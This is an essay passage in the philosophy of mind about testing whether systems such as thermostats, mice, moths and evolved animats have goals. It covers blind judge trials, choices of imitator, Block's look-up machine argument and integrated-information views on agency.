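A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time can clearly tell the two systems apart, yet she fails one test in five. Lowering the pass mark to 14 would raise her chance of passing to 91 per cent, but a guesser's chance would rise to 6 per cent. If the difference between the systems is so small that a judge is right only 60 per cent of the time, the test would need more than 200 trials for her to pass 80 per cent of the time without making it easier for guessers. So a candidate's failure in 20 trials is only weak evidence that it has no goal.

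These figures assume the trials are independent. If the experimenter used the same mouse and the same imitator throughout, the judge might notice that one dot always paused at corners. She could guess that this dot had the goal and pick it in all 20 trials. She would then get all 20 right or all wrong, and would have a 50% chance of passing by luck.

A judge can also identify the mouse from cues that have nothing to do with its goal. If real mice stop to sniff and the imitators don't, someone who knows about mice can pick out the mouse every time. Turing compared the interrogator's errors in two versions of his game, which suggests a remedy. The experimenter can run a second version in which the imitator is replaced by a simple planning program that pursues the stated goal and succeeds as often as the mouse does.

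A judge who considers only the goal should now choose the mouse half the time. If she chooses it 60 per cent of the time, she is identifying it by some other clue, and judges in the main test must then do better than 60 per cent. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time gets at least 15 right in 13 per cent of tests. Raising the pass mark to 17 would reduce this to 1.6 per cent, but even a judge who was right 80 per cent of the time would then pass only 41 per cent of tests.

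### A good imitator and a weak one

The heated room shows how much the test's result depends on the imitator. The candidate is the room with the working thermostat, and its supposed goal is to keep the temperature at about 20 °C. At the start, it is 5 °C outside and the windows are shut. The judge sees temperatures to the nearest degree, which should hide the small rises and falls as the thermostat switches the heating on and off.

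The table gives the temperature at which a second room settles, depending on which imitator controls its heater. The thermostat's own room stays at about 20 °C in every case.

| Imitator | Judge only watches | Outside air falls to −5 °C | Judge opens a window slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at half power all the time | 20 °C | 10 °C | 15 °C |
| Sets its power by the outside temperature | 20 °C | 20 °C | 15 °C |
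| Switches on below 20 °C and off above it | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |

A judge who may only watch has to guess in all three cases. If she can also change the outside temperature, she can identify the heater that always runs at half power. The heater that follows the weather supplies 0.2 × (20 − outside temperature) degrees an hour, which is exactly enough to keep the room at 20 degrees while the windows are shut, so she has to open a window to identify it.

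The last imitator is the thermostat's own rule. The experimenter would probably arrive at this rule if she fitted a model to a long record that included open windows, since no other rule would fit as well. If the rule counts as goal-free, the thermostat fails the test. If it doesn't, she has to use a worse imitator, and the thermostat passes. The blind test therefore can't settle whether the thermostat has a goal, because the experimenter must already decide that when she chooses which imitators to allow.

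In most cases, the judge's interventions will sometimes expose a difference and sometimes not. Suppose they expose one in a proportion *d* of the trials, and she guesses in the rest. She is then right in

*d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = (1 + *d*)/2

of the trials. If *d* is 0.6, this comes to 80 per cent, and her chance of passing the 20-trial test is 80 per cent. An improved imitator might halve *d* to 0.3. She would then be right 65 per cent of the time, and her chance of passing would fall to 25 per cent, although nothing about the candidate had changed. Allowing her two interventions in each trial would help. If each has an independent 0.3 chance of exposing a difference, *d* rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and her chance of passing to 64 per cent.

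A result such as "16 out of 20" therefore means little unless the experimenter reports how she built the imitator and what the judge could do. Rajcic and Søgaard object to this kind of dependence on a chosen model.

This dependence can be useful, because different imitators test different claims. An imitator that replays one recorded response can copy a knee jerk but not a torpedo. The moth would also pass against this imitator, because it follows the light when someone moves the light. An imitator that used the moth's own steering rule would match the moth wherever the light went, so the moth would fail. The cat would probably still pass against an imitator that used a rule fitted to her earlier hunts, because the rule would miss any tactic she hadn't used before.

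The bacterium seems closer to the moth. A rule that adjusts the rate of tumbling to recent changes in concentration should imitate it well, and the imitations will get better as biologists learn more about the cell. A perfect model of any organism would reduce the judge to guessing. It would be strange if the cat lost her goal because somebody had modelled her perfectly, so the experimenter should limit the imitator's data. The experimenter can fit the imitator only to behaviour from before the trials, and let the judge expose the candidate to something it has never experienced. The judge then succeeds only if the stated goal predicts the response to the new situation better than a summary of old responses does.

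### Looking for a stored goal

So far the judge has not looked inside the candidate, but some recent proposals involve doing so. The call for papers for the *2nd workshop on Goal-Directed Behavior in Life and Non-Life* (2025), part of the artificial life conference ALIFE 2025, stated that there was no established theory of goal-directed behaviour. Its open questions included when one may describe a nonliving physical system as goal-directed and what the minimal components of such behaviour are.

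*Bridging the Gap* (2025), a paper from the workshop, treats goals as a matter of degree and proposes "operational markers" for them. According to the paper, goals arise when a system meets these conditions:

- It is far from equilibrium.
- It acquires reliable information about its surroundings, and this information depends on its history.
- It uses the information in a control system that keeps it viable.

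The bacterium seems to meet all the conditions. The chemical tags on its receptors reflect the concentrations it has recently encountered, and the cell uses these tags to steer towards food. An experimenter could test this link by blocking the enzymes that change the tags and seeing whether the cell still found enough to eat. The thermostat fails the last condition because it doesn't maintain itself, and a simple one also keeps no record of past temperatures.

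*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, covers systems from simple dynamics to organisms and current AI. It distinguishes systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". Systems with these mechanisms robustly encode a preferred state and pursue it in different contexts. The paper proposes to tell the two kinds apart by intervention.

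One such intervention is to change the stored information and see whether the behaviour changes to match. The heated rooms suggest that this test isn't enough alone. The heater that follows the weather has the number 20 built into its formula. If someone changes it to 18, the heater supplies 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 °C an hour when it is 5 °C outside, and the closed room settles at 18 °C. The heater therefore seems to store a goal and adjust its output when that goal changes. But if the judge opens the window slightly, the room cools towards 5 + 2.6/0.3 ≈ 13.7 °C, while a thermostat set to 18 °C keeps its room at about 18 °C.

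Changing the stored number shows that it affects the outcome, and opening the window shows whether the system corrects for departures from that number. Requiring both would exclude the weather-following heater, which is presumably why the ICLR paper combines storing a preferred state with pursuing it across contexts. The thermostat meets both requirements, so it has a goal by this standard, though not by the standard in *Bridging the Gap*.

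An experimenter could also make these tests blind. An assistant might change the supposed goal in one copy of a system and an unrelated component in another, and a judge would have to tell from the copies' behaviour which one had the new goal.

### The judge and the look-up machine

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone can't establish that something is intelligent. He first considers how a human judge can be fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words and giving stock replies. The program ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private, even though Block's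 version of it takes about two hundred lines of code.

Human judges can also be too strict. Block imagines an intelligent machine that a judge rejects because of its "machinish" style. Judges of goals are probably both too gullible and too strict, since most of Heider and Simmel's students saw moving triangles as people, while many of us would hesitate to attribute a goal to a slime mould however well it solved a maze. A program could replace the human judge and calculate how well the stated goal predicts each record, as the formal scores do. This would remove the gullibility, but Block's other objection would apply even to a perfect judge.

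Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, all written down by its programmers. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and produces the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thinks it has no intelligence of its own and displays only that of its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

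Block claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligent. The processing doesn't have to resemble ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved just as we do but their minds were built on quite different engineering principles.

A look-up mouse would present the same problem for goals. Suppose that a mouse in a maze can find itself in any of four situations at each step, and that a table lists what a cheese-seeking mouse would do after every possible sequence of situations. A table for ten steps needs

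4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 million entries

which would fit on a cheap memory chip. In a ten-step test, the judge could block paths and move the cheese as much as she liked, and the look-up mouse would respond just as the real one did. It would pass whenever the real mouse passed, without ever working out how to get the cheese.

Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) is a behaviourist's reply to Block. Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but thinks this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that another person is whispering to him. He thinks Block's example even supports a version of behaviourism. Like Wittgenstein, he holds that, as far as psychology is concerned, the internal processes could be chaotic.

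A behaviourist about goals could likewise say that the look-up mouse behaves differently outside the test. When its table runs out after ten steps, it stops, even if the cheese is right in front of it. Its behaviour also has an unusual origin, because somebody had to fill in 1.4 million moves with the cheese in mind. The goal would then belong to whoever compiled the table, much as Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent.

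I find the first part of this reply weak in principle, because a bigger table could outlast any particular test, but quite strong in practice. A table for 100 steps would need about 2 × 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so a mouse that copes with 100 steps of whatever the judge thinks of can't be looking up its moves in one. It must be using something more compact, though that could still be a simple rule and not a goal. Block's machine shows that passing a test of fixed length doesn't logically guarantee a goal, but it gives a judge little reason to suspect that real animals use a lookup table.

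### Pretending to have a goal

Actors are a more realistic worry. Block reviews Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach's older argument against behaviourism, that someone who wants an ice cream won't necessarily take one. He may think what he's offered is axle grease, as a joke, or he may not want to owe anyone a favour. A desire produces behaviour only in combination with beliefs and other desires, so different combinations can produce the same behaviour.

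Hilary Putnam developed this into the idea of perfect actors, who feel pain but never show it, or show pain they don't feel. Block points out that something that doesn't feel pain could pretend that it did, but it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

Goals seem to fall between the two. Someone who pretends to want an ice cream must have some goal, such as pleasing the person offering it, but she needn't want the ice cream. A good enough actor could therefore pass the blind test for a goal she doesn't have. To expose her, the judge would have to change something that matters to her real goal, for instance by letting her think nobody was watching.

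The judge can also make the opposite error and miss a goal that exists. A prisoner who wants to escape may behave for months like someone who doesn't, and a paralysed person may want a drink and be unable to reach for it. Block addresses this problem for intelligence by speaking of capacities instead of dispositions, so that what matters is what the system would do given suitable motives and a working body. This remedy only partly works for goals. The judge can allow for paralysis, but she can't assume a motive, because the motive is what she is trying to discover.

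### Two creatures that catch the same blocks

Nobody will build Block's machine, but simulated creatures with differently organised brains have done equally well at the same task. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes an experiment in artificial evolution. Each creature, or "animat", lives at the bottom of a world of 16 by 36 squares, where blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right. It scores by catching blocks of size 1 ("food") and avoiding blocks of size 3 ("danger").

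An animat's brain has two sensors, two motors and at most four hidden elements. Each element is either on or off, and none were connected at the start. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations through random mutation and selection for high scores. Thirteen of them produced animats that caught every small block and avoided every large one.

Albantakis compares two of these perfect animats. In one, signals pass one way, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, the hidden elements also affect each other. Six of the 13 successful populations evolved this kind of feedback.

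Saying that both animats are trying to catch small blocks describes their behaviour perfectly, but Albantakis doubts that we can learn anything about the animats themselves from it. One way to find out would be to measure how much information an animat's internal state holds about the falling block beyond what its sensors already provide at that moment. A camera scores 0 on this measure because it only copies what is in front of it. In a similar task, animats with ten hidden elements scored only about 0.6 bits, so they apparently managed without much of an internal picture of the blocks.

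Albantakis also objects more generally that such measures record a correlation an outside observer finds between the brain and the world, and that the brain may not use it. The same objection applies to probes that recover a map from a language model's activity.

Her alternative comes from integrated information theory, a controversial theory of consciousness. Suppose one divides a system into parts in the way that loses the least information about the system's own past and future. The theory's central quantity, Φ, is roughly the amount lost. If each switch in a row only sets the next, no switch in the row affects the first, and Φ is 0. If two switches set each other, separating them loses information, so Φ is greater than 0.

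The animat without feedback therefore has a Φ of 0. Albantakis calls it a cascade of switches and thinks any boundary an observer draws around part of it is arbitrary. In the other animat, the two hidden elements form a unit with causal borders of its own. She concludes that we can't infer agency from behaviour that appears goal-directed, and that we have to ask what a system is, rather than what it does, to know whether goals mean anything to it.

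She thinks integration is necessary for having goals but far from sufficient, so she doesn't claim that the second animat has them. Its inner unit has at most three mechanisms (each of the two hidden elements, and the two acting together), and she thinks having goals of one's own takes an enormous number.

A behaviourist can reply that the tests give the right answer about these animats. Their wiring is fixed for life, so if the experimenter reversed the rules and large blocks became food, both would keep catching small ones, and only their descendants could change, through selection. By the standard of the outcome-change experiments, neither animat has the goal of getting food, and Albantakis would agree that neither has goals of its own.

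The two sides would disagree about a more capable creature. Albantakis accepts that a brain without feedback could in principle do any task, given enough elements and time. Suppose a creature with such a brain got round every barrier, stopped working for worthless food and learned new cues as quickly as a rat. The behaviourist would say that refusing it a goal because its signals run one way was the sort of chauvinism Block warned against in the case of the Martians. Albantakis could answer that there was no unified system there to have the goal. Whether that answer is good depends on whether a goal needs a unified owner, and the simulations don't provide evidence about that.

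Behaviour can sometimes reveal the internal structure too. Animats evolved more integrated brains with more mechanisms when they had a harder task, catching blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoiding sizes 4 and 5. That task required more memory, which feedback can provide with few switches. A row of ten switches can pass a signal for ten steps before losing it, whereas two switches that keep resetting each other can hold it indefinitely. So if a judge knows that a creature has only ten switches, she can give it a brief signal, wait longer than ten steps and see whether the signal still affects what it does. If it does, some switches must feed back, unless the creature has stored the signal outside its brain, for example by moving to a different square.
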